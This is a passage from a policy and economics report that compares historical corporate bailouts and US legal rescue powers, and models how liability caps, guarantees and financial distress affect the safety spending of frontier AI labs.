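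| AIG, 2008 | Demands for cash on insurance it had sold against mortgage losses | Federal Reserve emergency lending, then TARP | Up to $182 billion | Shareholders, who lost about 80% of the company at once | Gain of about $23 billion |
| General Motors, 2008–09 | Collapse of sales and credit | TARP | About $50 billion | Shareholders lost everything, and bondholders lost a large part | Loss of about $11 billion |
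| Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, 2023 | Bank run | An exception in deposit insurance law | Full cover for all deposits, at a cost of roughly $20 billion | Shareholders, some bondholders, and other banks through a levy | No direct cost |
| British Energy, 2002–05 | Fall in electricity prices | Existing powers and a new act of Parliament | £650 million loan, and cover for about £5 billion of nuclear liabilities | Shareholders kept 2.5%, and creditors took shares for debt | Still rising |

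The rescue of Lockheed set the American precedent. In February 1971 Rolls-Royce, which made the engines for Lockheed's new airliner, went into receivership, and Lockheed's talks with its banks over $600 million in new financing broke down. Until then, Lockheed could probably have managed without help, according to *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984), a study by GAO, the federal audit office. Supporters of a rescue warned that bankruptcy would cost about 60,000 jobs, disrupt military supply and leave only two American makers of large airliners. The rescue bill passed the Senate by one vote.

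Congress demanded much more from Chrysler. The company's workers, lenders, suppliers and others had to contribute at least $1.43 billion, and a federal board could veto any contract worth $10 million or more. Chrysler repaid the guaranteed loans seven years early, and the government then sold its warrants at a profit.

That profit doesn't prove the rescue was free. *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (Block, 1992) notes that the government took a risk commercial lenders had refused. If the guarantees had a one-in-four chance of costing the full $1.2 billion, their expected cost was about $300 million when the government signed them, and the $311 million from the warrants roughly covered that. If the chance was one in two, the expected cost was $600 million, and Chrysler got a subsidy of nearly $300 million even though the Treasury came out ahead.

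The airline rescue of 2001 is the closest precedent for a lab whose model helps terrorists cause a disaster. Airlines were responsible for screening passengers at the time, so victims' families could have sued them for far more than they could pay. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they already had and set up a public fund to pay victims. Two months later, it transferred screening from the airlines to a new federal agency.

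In 2020 the Treasury paid airlines to keep their staff during the pandemic and required the airlines to repay less than a third of the money. The airlines couldn't pay dividends or buy back shares for a time, but shareholders kept their stakes. No other rescue in the table was as generous to owners, probably because nobody blamed the airlines for the pandemic.

AIG's rescue treated its shareholders much worse than its creditors. The Federal Reserve lent the insurer $85 billion in September 2008 and took almost 80% of its shares in return. The banks that had bought protection from AIG got everything it owed them. A lender could therefore conclude that lending to such a company was safe, while a shareholder would conclude that owning its shares was risky.

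The government rescued General Motors with money from TARP, which Congress had set up for financial institutions, showing how broadly an administration can interpret a law. A bill to lend to the carmakers failed in the Senate on 11 December 2008, and eight days later President George W. Bush announced loans to them from TARP. By March 2009 the Treasury had allocated about $36 billion to the car industry, according to GAO. General Motors then went through Chapter 11 in forty days, with the government as its lender and afterwards its majority owner. Its old shareholders got nothing, and its chief executive had already lost his job. A lab that private lenders refused to finance in bankruptcy could go through the same process, if the government had the money.

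Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and most of the bank's deposits exceeded the $250,000 federal insurance limit. Three days later regulators promised to cover all the deposits. An insurance pool that the industry pays into bears the cost of this kind of rescue, which Block calls a "special fund" bailout, but AI labs have no such pool.

### British Energy and the cost of shutting down safely

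British Energy ran eight nuclear power stations that supplied about a fifth of Britain's electricity. Wholesale prices fell below its costs, and in September 2002 it asked the government for help. A failed nuclear operator can't switch off its plants and sell them as an ordinary power company can, because spent fuel needs cooling and guarding for decades after a reactor stops earning money. A bankrupt company couldn't pay for this, so the costs would have fallen on the state whether or not it rescued British Energy.

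The government therefore took over most of the cost of old fuel and promised to cover any shortfall in the fund for dismantling the reactors. In return, the fund got a claim on 65% of British Energy's spare cash. The French company EDF bought British Energy in 2009, and the fund shared in the proceeds. But the estimated cost of dismantling the reactors kept rising, and the Treasury put a further £10.7 billion into the fund between 2020 and 2022.

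If a lab failed, someone would still have to guard its model weights and shut down its agents, though this would cost far less than dismantling nuclear reactors. A government can take over such safety obligations and still let the owners lose nearly everything, as happened with British Energy.

### Companies that governments let fail

Lehman Brothers, which had more than $600 billion of debt, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, later said that the Fed had no legal power to save Lehman because it lacked enough good collateral. The economist Laurence Ball examined Lehman's accounts and concluded in 2018 that it did have enough, and that officials refused mainly for political reasons. The panic that followed the bankruptcy made it much harder to refuse help to the next large financial company, AIG. The Fed rescued AIG on 16 September with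 a loan under the same section of the law that it would have used for Lehman.

WorldCom's failure looks most like what might happen to a lab. It and other telecom companies had borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to build fibre-optic networks for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after an accounting fraud came to light, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. The company employed tens of thousands of people and carried traffic for the armed forces, yet no serious rescue plan emerged. The network kept working throughout the bankruptcy, creditors took over the company, and Verizon later bought it. Other companies went on using the fibre for decades, but AI chips would lose most of their value within a few years, so lenders to a failed lab's data centres would probably recover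 less.

Solyndra, a solar panel maker, failed in September 2011. The Energy Department had guaranteed a $535 million loan to the company and eased the terms once, when the company got into trouble, but then declined to do more. Taxpayers lost more than $500 million. Solyndra employed about 1,100 people, and its customers could easily buy cheaper panels elsewhere. The case is some evidence that a government with a stake in a company will not always protect it.

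The government refused to rescue the owners of the railway company Penn Central in 1970 and ended up paying far more to keep the service running. Penn Central had asked for a $200 million guarantee under the Defense Production Act, but members of Congress objected to using defence powers to bail out a private company, and the railway went bankrupt that June. Its trains kept running at a loss. Congress then created Conrail to take over the lines of Penn Central and other bankrupt railways, and spent about $7 billion on it, according to GAO.

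### What separated the rescued companies from the rest

People often cite five features to explain why governments rescue some companies and not others. Penn Central and WorldCom suggest a sixth, which is whether the company's service would continue in bankruptcy. The last column shows the scores for a frontier lab that fails alone. A high score means a rescue is more likely.

| Feature | Rescues that fit | Cases that don't fit | A frontier lab |
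|---|---|---|---|
| Losses spread within days | AIG, Silicon Valley Bank | Lehman fell just as fast and got no help | Medium: its suppliers and their lenders would suffer quickly, but probably not the banking system |
| Many jobs | Chrysler, General Motors, airlines | WorldCom was a large employer, and Silicon Valley Bank was not | Low: thousands of staff, not hundreds of thousands |
| Defence role | Lockheed, and Chrysler as the only maker of the M-1 tank | WorldCom served the armed forces | Medium, and rising as agencies adopt its models |
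| No substitute | British Energy | Chrysler's customers could have bought other cars | Low, if the other labs are healthy |
| Service would stop in bankruptcy | Silicon Valley Bank, Chrysler in 1979 | Some airlines flew on in bankruptcy | Medium: current models could run, but training might stop |
| Legal power already available | AIG, General Motors, Silicon Valley Bank | Congress created new powers for Lockheed, Chrysler and the airlines | Low |

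Whether a firm could keep serving customers in bankruptcy comes closest to separating the firms that were rescued from those that weren't, though no feature does so cleanly. Most people GAO interviewed about Chrysler believed bankruptcy would have led to liquidation, because buyers avoid cars from a company that may not be there to honour the warranty. Customers had no such reason to leave WorldCom's network. Lehman is the main exception, since it was allowed to fail even though its trading stopped almost at once. Many people now consider letting it fail a mistake.

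The legal power mostly determines how fast a rescue can happen and who has to approve it. Chrysler asked for help in the summer of 1979 and got its law in January 1980. The airlines got theirs in eleven days, when almost everyone in Congress agreed. A lab with two years of cash could probably wait for Congress, but one whose lenders all stopped lending in the same week might not.

On these scores, a lab that failed through its own overspending would resemble WorldCom more than any company in the table of rescues. If all the independent labs failed together, the scores for contagion and substitutes would rise, and the situation would be more like the car industry's in 2008.

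These comparisons are weak evidence. There are only about a dozen cases, and six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, so anyone could find a combination that fits the outcomes in hindsight. The cases are also the famous ones, while thousands of other companies went bankrupt in the same period without anyone suggesting a rescue. Counting them would make rescues look very rare. Block recalls that officials also turned down the securities firm Drexel Burnham Lambert in 1990 and the airlines in 1991, refusals that are now nearly forgotten.

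### What the Federal Reserve could do

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, a Depression-era provision, lets the Fed lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In the crisis of 2007–09, the Fed used it for financial companies other than banks for the first time since the 1930s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020). At that time the Fed could lend to any single company, and it used this power to rescue AIG.

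Congress narrowed the Fed's emergency lending power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed may now make emergency loans only through a programme with "broad-based eligibility", which under its own rules must be open to at least five borrowers. The programme's purpose must be to supply cash to the financial system and "not to aid a failing financial company", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending*. The Treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance, and the collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses (Federal Reserve, 2015).

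The Fed also can't lend to an insolvent borrower, which the act defines as a company already in an insolvency proceeding. In a letter about the new rule, the Federal Reserve (2015) said it had widened the definition to include companies that had generally not paid their undisputed debts during the previous 90 days. A lab that had stopped paying its computing bills could therefore be ineligible for a loan even if it had not filed for bankruptcy.

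A loan to OpenAI alone would break these rules. A programme for five labs would meet the minimum number, but officials would find it hard to argue that its purpose was to supply cash to the financial system.

The Fed could more easily help investors who lend to the cloud companies that rent computing power to the labs. In 2009 it lent to investors who held securities backed by car loans and credit-card debt, so that they would keep buying them. It could do the same for data-centre debt. Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of data-centre bonds and can't find buyers for them during a panic. If the Fed lent it $850 million against the bonds, the fund could repay its own investors without selling them, and cloud companies could find buyers for new bonds. The labs would benefit only indirectly, because the cloud companies could refinance their debt and would be under less pressure to demand immediate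 payment from them.

In 2020 the Fed also bought corporate bonds, including those of Apple and Microsoft. That programme covered companies with investment-grade credit ratings and some that had recently lost them. If the Fed repeated it in an AI crash, it would help the largest cloud companies and do little for an independent lab with heavy losses.

Such lending would still need money to absorb losses. In 2020 Congress provided that money. The Senate's bill put $500 billion into the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a Treasury account, for loans, guarantees and investments, according to beSpacific's *CRS*. The fund also has tens of billions of dollars of its own, which the Treasury can use without a vote in Congress. In 2023 the Treasury set aside $25 billion of that money to protect the Fed against losses on loans to banks. But the fund's legal purpose is to keep exchange rates stable, and using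 it to pay a lab's bills would stretch that purpose further than any administration has so far.

### The Defense Production Act and federal loans

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has fewer restrictions. Title III lets the president buy, or promise to buy, an industrial resource or a "critical technology item", and pay for new production capacity. He may do this "without regard to the limitations of existing law", but can spend only money that Congress has provided, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

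To use the act for an AI lab, President Trump would probably begin by declaring that computing power or frontier models are essential to national defence. He has already made such findings for natural gas and the electricity grid. Funding would be a bigger obstacle. Congress provided $1 billion in 2025, available until September 2027, and the administration has been spending it on energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for coal power stations, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $50 million for power lines. If the projects receive the full amounts, about $408 million will remain, some of which may go to a Texas oil refinery.

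Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 average about $194 million a day, so the remaining $408 million would cover roughly two days.

Federal loan programmes are much larger. The Energy Department, for example, lent $1 billion in November 2025 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital can lend as much as $200 billion, according to *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026). But these programmes are meant to finance energy projects and military supply chains, so officials would have to show that a lab's unpaid rent belonged in one of those categories.

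Budget law also limits such loans by requiring an agency to set aside money for the loss it expects. If it lends $10 billion and expects to lose 20%, it needs $2 billion from Congress or from a fee the borrower pays. The worse a lab's finances, the more money the agency needs, so the programmes suit healthy borrowers better than failing ones. The Energy Department must also determine that there is a reasonable prospect of repayment, which is difficult when a lab's investors will no longer fund it.

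However, officials have more freedom once a company has a federal loan. In 2025 the Energy Department agreed to defer payments from Lithium Americas, a mining company, and got warrants for 5% of its shares, as CBS News reports. Such a deferral needs no new law and would be available to any data-centre developer that had borrowed from the department before the trouble started.

### Turning grants into shares

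In August 2025 the Trump administration bought shares in Intel, the closest it had come to rescuing a large technology company without a vote in Congress. Intel had fallen behind its competitors, delayed a factory in Ohio and reportedly considered breaking itself up. The Biden administration had promised it billions of dollars under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, but had tied the money to Intel's progress on its factories.

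The Trump administration paid Intel's remaining grants early and took shares in exchange. It got 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, worth about $8.9 billion, according to Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism*. This gave it about 10% of the company. The Commerce Department also released Intel from most of its obligations under the earlier award, Lawfare reports. The government gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits it produced, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

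The Intel deal resembled a bailout in that the company got money sooner and on easier terms because it was in difficulty. It was not strictly a bailout, because Intel was not close to bankruptcy. Intel's shares rose more than sixfold in ten months, then fell by almost 40% between June and August 2026. Lincicome argues that the gain partly reflects political favour, citing reports that the White House pressed Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX to do business with Intel.

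The same method would not work for a frontier lab today because labs have no large unpaid grants to convert into shares. An agency could pay a lab in advance for several years of service and ask for shares in return, but it would have to find the money in its existing budget. A chip supplier whose CHIPS Act award has not been fully paid out would be easier to help.

The legal basis for these deals is thin. None of the laws the administration has cited expressly allows it to buy shares in an American company, according to the Cato Institute's *The Government's Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation*. Congress has explicitly granted such a power before, in TARP and the pandemic law of 2020. Lawfare finds the administration's broad reading of the CHIPS Act defensible, and notes that a company that has agreed to a deal is unlikely to sue over it. Taking a controlling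 stake, as the government did in AIG and General Motors, could be harder to defend, because a 1945 law restricts agencies from acquiring a corporation to act on the government's behalf without specific authority.

### How many companies the government partly owns

The figure of 41 companies that circulated in late November 2026 overstates what the government owned. According to the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, 22 of the 41 deals had only been announced, 15 had closed, and four had closed in part. Even a closed deal may have given the government only warrants. The count leaves out investments by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency with its own legal power to buy shares.

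The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* includes that agency and counts 29 deals worth $26.5 billion, with a third of the money going to Intel. The portfolio had grown quickly from the 31 companies Cato counted in mid-August. Lincicome lists industries from steel and minerals to chips, nuclear power and quantum computing, but no frontier lab. Talks on a stake in OpenAI had not produced a deal by the summer.

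Some of the newer stakes give the government a lot of control. In September 2026 the Pentagon committed $450 million to Elmet, which makes tungsten parts for missiles. According to the Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, the Pentagon can appoint a director, block certain financing and dividends, and, without declaring an emergency, reserve all the capacity of the projects it funds. Similar terms at an AI lab would let the government direct scarce chips to military work, or possibly to safety testing.

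A defence bill in the Senate would explicitly allow the Pentagon to buy shares until 2037, but only in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. It would therefore not authorise a stake in an AI lab. CBS News reports that President Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but was worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

### The cheapest rescue without Congress

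Suppose an independent lab needed $20 billion within a month and Congress refused to vote. The Fed could not lend to it, the Defense Production Act fund would be far too small, and a federal loan would take too long to arrange and might not be legal. The administration could buy more from the lab and defer any payments the lab or its landlords owed the government, which might provide a few billion dollars.

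The government could do more by persuading other companies to pay. In 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the main creditors of Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion. No public money was used. The White House's reported pressure on Intel's customers and its lobbying of Nvidia's board suggest that this administration would be comfortable doing the same. Google and Microsoft can afford $20 billion, and either might want the lab's staff and customers.

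Competition law would normally block such a purchase, but it has an exception called the "failing firm defense". Under the Justice Department's definition when Block wrote, officials could accept a merger that reduced competition if one company was about to run out of money, could not reorganise in bankruptcy, and had looked for a less harmful buyer without success. Block counts the defence as a hidden bailout when it lets through a merger the government would otherwise have challenged. The lab's creditors would get their money from a private buyer, and the public would face higher prices and less choice as a result. A safety regulator would also have one fewer independent lab to compare with the others.

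### Overt and covert bailouts

Chrysler received what Block calls overt help, through loan guarantees, and covert help, through a tax rule that in effect let loss-making companies sell their unused deductions. It reported $68.3 million of gains from the rule between 1981 and 1983.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the permitting bill in Congress a covert bailout. Their best evidence is a clause about the cost of connecting data centres to the grid. A utility would not have to collect the money in advance if it had "reasonable financial assurances" that it could recover the cost from the data centre's owner or operator, which is often a shell company with few assets. If a utility spent $500 million on power lines for a data centre and the shell company failed after paying $100 million, the utility's other customers could have to pay the remaining $400 million. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also say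 that the Securities and Exchange Commission in effect exempted some data-centre debt from important rules in the summer of 2026, which makes it easier to sell risky debt to investors.

Block defines a bailout as help meant to prevent the failure of a company or industry in distress. The usual reply that such measures help the whole industry, including companies that need no help, therefore doesn't by itself show that they aren't bailouts. One of Block's examples is a 1981 law that gave steelmakers more time to meet clean-air rules. Every steel company that qualified could use it, but it was a bailout because Congress gave the industry's financial trouble as the reason for it.

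By that definition, the permitting bill is not currently a bailout, because the leading labs were raising record sums when the Senate passed it. Its grid clause could shift losses onto the public later, so it resembles a small backstop that nobody has had to use yet. If Congress relaxed the same rules during a crash to save developers who couldn't pay, that would fit the definition much better.

The limits on cybersecurity claims that the White House asked for in November 2026 are closer to a covert bailout than the permitting bill is. When Congress limited the airlines' liability in 2001, it also created a fund for the victims and had the federal government take over airport screening. If agencies adopt the new limits without similar measures and a lab's model breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital would pay for much of the damage and the lab would keep control over testing its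 models.

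## Models of how guarantees, limited liability and distress change one lab's care

If the law caps what a lab owes for an accident, victims bear more of the loss, but the lab doesn't necessarily become less careful. Its care depends on how its owners weigh the cost of a precaution against what an accident would cost them. Economists study this with simple models of a single firm, in which "care" means anything the firm spends or gives up to make an accident less likely or less damaging. For a lab, that includes longer testing, better protection of model weights and delayed releases. The simplest models leave out competitors, who can make a delay much more expensive.

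### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a lab is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of doing $1,000 billion of harm to outsiders. A $3 billion precaution would cut the chance to 1%. It would prevent $10 billion of harm on average (1% of $1,000 billion), for a net gain to society of $7 billion. But the owners can lose only what the lab is worth, $100 billion. The precaution would save them $1 billion on average (1% of $100 billion), so they decline to spend $3 billion on it.

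Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the general case. A firm chooses a level of care, x, measured by what it costs. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar of care reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does a fixed amount of harm, L. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)L

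A firm with assets y, smaller than L, can lose only y. If it cares only about its average gains and losses, it minimises

x + p(x)y

At the socially optimal level of care, the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected harm. The firm stops earlier, when the last dollar saves it one dollar of its own expected losses. Shavell proved that a firm takes no care if its assets are below some threshold, and that above the threshold care rises with assets.

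Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, any further harm no longer affects the firm's decision. The owners in the example would value the precaution at $1 billion whether the model could cause $200 billion of harm or $10,000 billion. They would pay for the precaution only if they had more than $300 billion to lose.

Debt reduces what owners have to lose. If the lab borrowed $60 billion against its assets and paid the money out to shareholders, they would have only $40 billion at stake, and the precaution would be worth $0.4 billion to them. Lenders with collateral would also be paid before the victims, so a firm can deliberately make itself judgment-proof by borrowing this way.

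Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes on a dangerous activity at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. In the lab's case, releasing the model without the precaution causes $20 billion of expected harm, of which the owners bear $2 billion. If they expect to earn $5 billion from the release, they go ahead. Society loses from the release unless customers and others gain at least $15 billion more than they pay.

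The best economic argument for limiting what labs owe is that outsiders can benefit a great deal from their work. Hou (2023) shows that full liability makes a firm more careful but raises its costs, so the firm produces less than would be best for everyone. Limited liability has the opposite effects, and it can be the better rule when the benefits to outsiders are large. But Hou also finds that liability affects a firm's scale less as competition grows, and that making firms pay for more of the damage then improves efficiency. The frontier labs compete fiercely, so this finding favours more liability for them.

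### Strict liability, negligence and the cost of care

The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. If the law required the $3 billion precaution, a lab that took it would owe nothing after an accident, while a lab that skipped it would run a 2% risk of losing everything. Owners with $100 billion at stake would still skip it, because their average loss would be $2 billion, less than the precaution costs. Owners would pay for the precaution if they had more than $150 billion at stake, compared with more than $300 billion under strict liability.

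Shavell proved in general that negligence induces efficient care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does. This advantage depends on courts knowing which precautions a lab should have taken, and courts have few settled standards for frontier models.

Shavell also assumed that care takes effort rather than money, so it doesn't reduce what victims can collect. But safety work at a lab costs a great deal of money. The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a judgment-proof firm in effect gets a subsidy for such spending, because an accident would have taken the money anyway. Trout notes that this subsidy is tiny for rare disasters. Even with the precaution in place, there is a 1% chance of an accident in which the $3 billion spent on it would have gone to victims, so the subsidy saves the owners 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn,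 2002) shows that the comparison between the two liability rules can reverse when care costs money. It doesn't reverse in this example, because the threshold under strict liability falls only from $300 billion to $297 billion.

### What an expected rescue changes

If the owners believe that the state would rescue them in half of such disasters, by paying the victims and leaving their shares intact, they expect an accident to cost them an average of $50 billion instead of $100 billion. The precaution is then worth $0.5 billion to them instead of $1 billion.

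The lab had already refused to spend $3 billion on this precaution, so expecting a rescue doesn't change that decision. It does make the lab refuse precautions that cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion. Expecting a rescue could also make a richer lab refuse the $3 billion precaution. If its owners had $400 billion at stake, they would value the precaution at $4 billion without a rescue and pay for it. With an even chance of rescue, they would value it at $2 billion and refuse. The expectation of a rescue therefore does the most damage at labs whose owners have enough to lose that liability would otherwise make them take precautions.

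The effect depends heavily on what the owners expect to keep. The table applies different terms to the lab with $100 billion at stake.

| What the owners expect after a disaster | Their average loss | What the precaution is worth to them |
|---|---|---|
| No rescue | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Rescue in half of cases, with shares untouched | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Rescue in half of cases, with owners keeping a fifth, as at AIG | $90 billion | $0.9 billion |
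| Certain rescue, with owners losing everything | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Claims capped at $20 billion | $20 billion | $0.2 billion |

A rescue that cancels the shares doesn't change the owners' incentives, even if everyone knows it is coming, because the owners lose the same $100 billion whether or not the state compensates victims and keeps the lab's models running. The cap on claims does the most harm to those incentives.

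Courts can have a similar effect without any rescue. If victims could prove in only half of cases that the lab's model caused the damage, the owners would again lose $50 billion on average.

### Why lenders matter even if the owners lose everything

A rescue that wipes out the owners usually still protects the lenders, who might otherwise have pressed the lab to be careful. Suppose the lab also owes $50 billion, and its lenders expect to lose $40 billion in a disaster. The precaution is worth 1% of $40 billion to them, or $0.4 billion. They could cut the lab's interest by up to that much if it takes the precaution, or make the precaution a condition of the loan. Owners and lenders together would be willing to pay $1.4 billion for it. If the lenders expect the state to repay them, they have no reason to do either, and the total falls back to $1 billion.

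Lenders also need some reason to fear an accident. *Debt structure and environmental compliance* (Van Tassel) models a firm that can borrow to pay for pollution control. The firm takes account of the harm only once public enforcement reaches a minimum level, which rises with the size of the pollution. The loan contract then adds private oversight. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) studies a 2008 American court ruling that exposed some companies' creditors to clean-up costs.

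Lenders are probably better at checking a lab's finances than its models. A bank can judge whether a lab has ordered too much computing capacity, but it would struggle to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Losing lenders' scrutiny therefore raises commercial risk more than the risk of accidents, unless the lenders hire people who can assess both.

### Gambling with the lenders' money

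The problem so far has been that owners lose too little in an accident. When a company is close to default, its owners have almost nothing left to lose, and they can gain from a gamble that makes the company as a whole worse off. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this kind of gamble in 1976, and economists now call it risk-shifting.

Suppose a lab has to repay $100 billion. A safe plan would leave it with $90 billion for certain, all of which would go to the lenders. A risky plan has a 40% chance of producing $150 billion and a 60% chance of producing $20 billion.

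| | Total | Lenders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | $90 billion | $90 billion | nothing |
| Risky plan succeeds (40%) | $150 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Risky plan fails (60%) | $20 billion | $20 billion | nothing |
| Risky plan, on average | $72 billion | $52 billion | $20 billion |

On average, the risky plan costs the lenders $38 billion and gives the owners $20 billion, a net loss of $18 billion. The owners prefer it because they would otherwise get nothing.

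Lenders anticipate this, so they charge even careful owners more interest from the start or write loan terms that forbid the riskiest choices. A government guarantee removes their reason to do either. If the state had promised to repay the whole $100 billion, the safe plan would cost taxpayers an average of $10 billion and the risky one $48 billion, and the lenders wouldn't care which plan the lab chose.

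The risky plan might endanger no one outside the company, for example if a lab cuts its prices or stakes its cash on one enormous training run. Skipping precautions is also a gamble, since it saves money now and usually nothing goes wrong. Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, apply the idea to dirty production methods, which cut a firm's short-term costs but expose it to large environmental liabilities. They find evidence that oil and gas firms pollute more per unit of output as their finances worsen. But a distressed firm may also shrink, and a lab that can't afford its next training run won't build a more dangerous model.

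The $3 billion precaution looks even worse to owners who have chosen the risky plan. They bear its cost only if the plan succeeds, which has a 40% chance, so it costs them $1.2 billion on average and lenders bear the rest. But the owners have only $20 billion at stake on average, so cutting the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth about $0.2 billion to them. That is about a sixth of what the precaution costs them, compared with a third at the lab with $100 billion to lose, so they still refuse it.

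Distressed owners may even turn down precautions that would pay for themselves. Suppose a $3 billion security upgrade would raise the lab's value under the safe plan from $90 billion to $95 billion. If the owners paid for it, the lenders would get the whole $5 billion gain. Economists call this debt overhang, and it is the obstacle to pollution control in Van Tassel's model. The lenders would gain by paying for the upgrade, but a lab with dozens of lenders and landlords might not get them to agree in time.

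Owners gamble less if they expect to keep something in a default. Morellec and Valta (2017) argue that when lenders can't fully enforce their contracts, companies invest more and take less risk as they approach distress. In the example, the safe plan would become as attractive as the risky one only if the owners kept just over a quarter of the company's value in a default. American shareholders often get nothing in bankruptcy, so this effect probably reduces the incentive to gamble without removing it.

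### A future worth protecting

These examples include only what the owners could lose today. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley argued that a bank's owners also protect its charter, the licence that lets it operate. A charter brings years of good profits when competition is limited, and the owners lose it if the bank fails. He argued that American banks had taken growing risks because stronger competition had made their charters less valuable.

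Although a lab has no charter, its models, customers and staff should earn money for years. Suppose these future profits are worth $300 billion to the owners, who also have $100 billion in present assets. An accident that closed the lab would cost them $400 billion. The precaution would be worth $4 billion to them, and they would pay for it without any new law.

This qualification matters for the leading labs because most of their market value consists of expected profits. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion, far more than the cash it held. If its owners believed that valuation and expected to lose all of it in a $1,000 billion accident, they would value the precaution at $8.5 billion, close to the $10 billion it is worth to society.

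But this protection weakens when a lab's prospects worsen. A weak model or a fall in AI shares can cut expected profits by hundreds of billions of dollars while the danger to outsiders stays the same. Expected profits also protect solvent labs better than failing ones. If the safe plan in the risk-shifting example produced $120 billion instead of $90 billion, the owners would get $20 billion after repaying the debt, the same as the risky plan's average payoff to them. If surviving also brought future profits worth $50 billion, the safe plan would be worth $70 billion to them and the risky one $40 billion, so they would choose the safe plan. If the safe plan produced only $90 billion, however, the lab would default under it and the owners would lose those future profits. The risky plan would still be worth $40 billion to them, up from $20 billion without the future profits, so expecting those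 profits would give them more reason to gamble.

If investors believed in the $50 billion of future profits, they would lend the lab the missing $10 billion, and the owners wouldn't need to gamble. The danger arises when the people running the lab believe in its future but nobody else will fund it.

Gilpatric and Butler, in *Debt Matters*, add that financial restructuring is costly in itself, and that firms try to avoid those costs even when they are far from default. In their model, this can make a firm either more cautious or more willing to take risks. A lab with plenty of cash might turn down an even bet because losing would drive away customers and staff, while a lab that has already lost them might accept it.

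A guarantee can also make a lab's future more valuable to its owners. Full state backing for $100 billion of debt could save a lab about $3 billion a year in interest. If investors valued that saving at ten times the yearly amount, the owners would have another $30 billion to lose, and a precaution that cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point would be worth $0.3 billion more to them. This added incentive would partly make up for the scrutiny that protected lenders no longer provide, but it exists only if the owners lose everything in an accident.

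### Fear of low profits and fear of liability

Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric combined several of these effects in a 2017 model that Trout describes in detail. A firm in their model can fail because its profits are too low or because it owes too much after an accident. Either way, the owners lose their current assets and all future profits, whether the firm closes or its creditors take it over. Spending on care makes failure from an accident less likely, but it also uses up cash, which makes failure from low profits more likely.

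If liability is the greater threat, owners may take more care than a company with unlimited money would. Suppose the lab with $400 billion at stake has $100 billion in present assets and faces an accident that would do $150 billion of harm. The claims would bankrupt it, unless investors would lend it money against its future profits. Cutting the chance of the accident by one percentage point prevents $1.5 billion of harm on average, so a $3 billion precaution would cost society more than it saves. The owners would still pay for it, because it saves them $4 billion on average.

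If low profits are the greater threat, care falls below both the efficient level and the level the simple judgment-proof model predicts. In the example of the $1,000 billion accident, the same lab would value the precaution at $4 billion. Suppose that spending $3 billion on it also raises the chance of running out of money before the next share sale by half a percentage point. That risk costs the owners another $2 billion on average, so the precaution costs them $5 billion in total and they refuse it. The danger to the public and the lab's legal liability are unchanged, but the lab takes less care because it is short of cash.

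In the model, the two kinds of rescue have opposite effects. Suppose the state would certainly save this lab and its owners from a commercial failure but not from an accident. Spending $3 billion on the precaution would no longer threaten the lab's survival, and the owners would pay for it because it is worth $4 billion to them. Now suppose they expect rescue in half of all failures of either kind. The precaution is then worth only $2 billion to them but costs them $4 billion, including $1 billion for the remaining risk of commercial failure, so they refuse it.

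This is the best theoretical case that a backstop could make a lab safer, but it has a serious weakness. The benefit arises only if the owners keep their shares in a commercial rescue, which would also give them less reason to limit how much computing capacity they order. They might use that capacity to build more capable models sooner, which could add more danger than the extra care removes. The state would also have to convince everyone that it would rescue the owners after a bad year but not after a disaster. If an accident drove away a lab's customers, its managers could present the losses as an ordinary commercial failure.

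Evans and Gilpatric built the model with pollution in mind, so they assume that care brings in no revenue. They also assume that most profits cluster around one typical result. Trout notes that a major product launch may instead be either a large success or a large failure, and that care can then rise and fall irregularly as a firm's assets grow. A lab that depends on its next model is in that position. Which threat is greater still matters, but we can no longer reliably predict how careful the lab will be from how much money it has.

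### Which assumptions fit frontier labs

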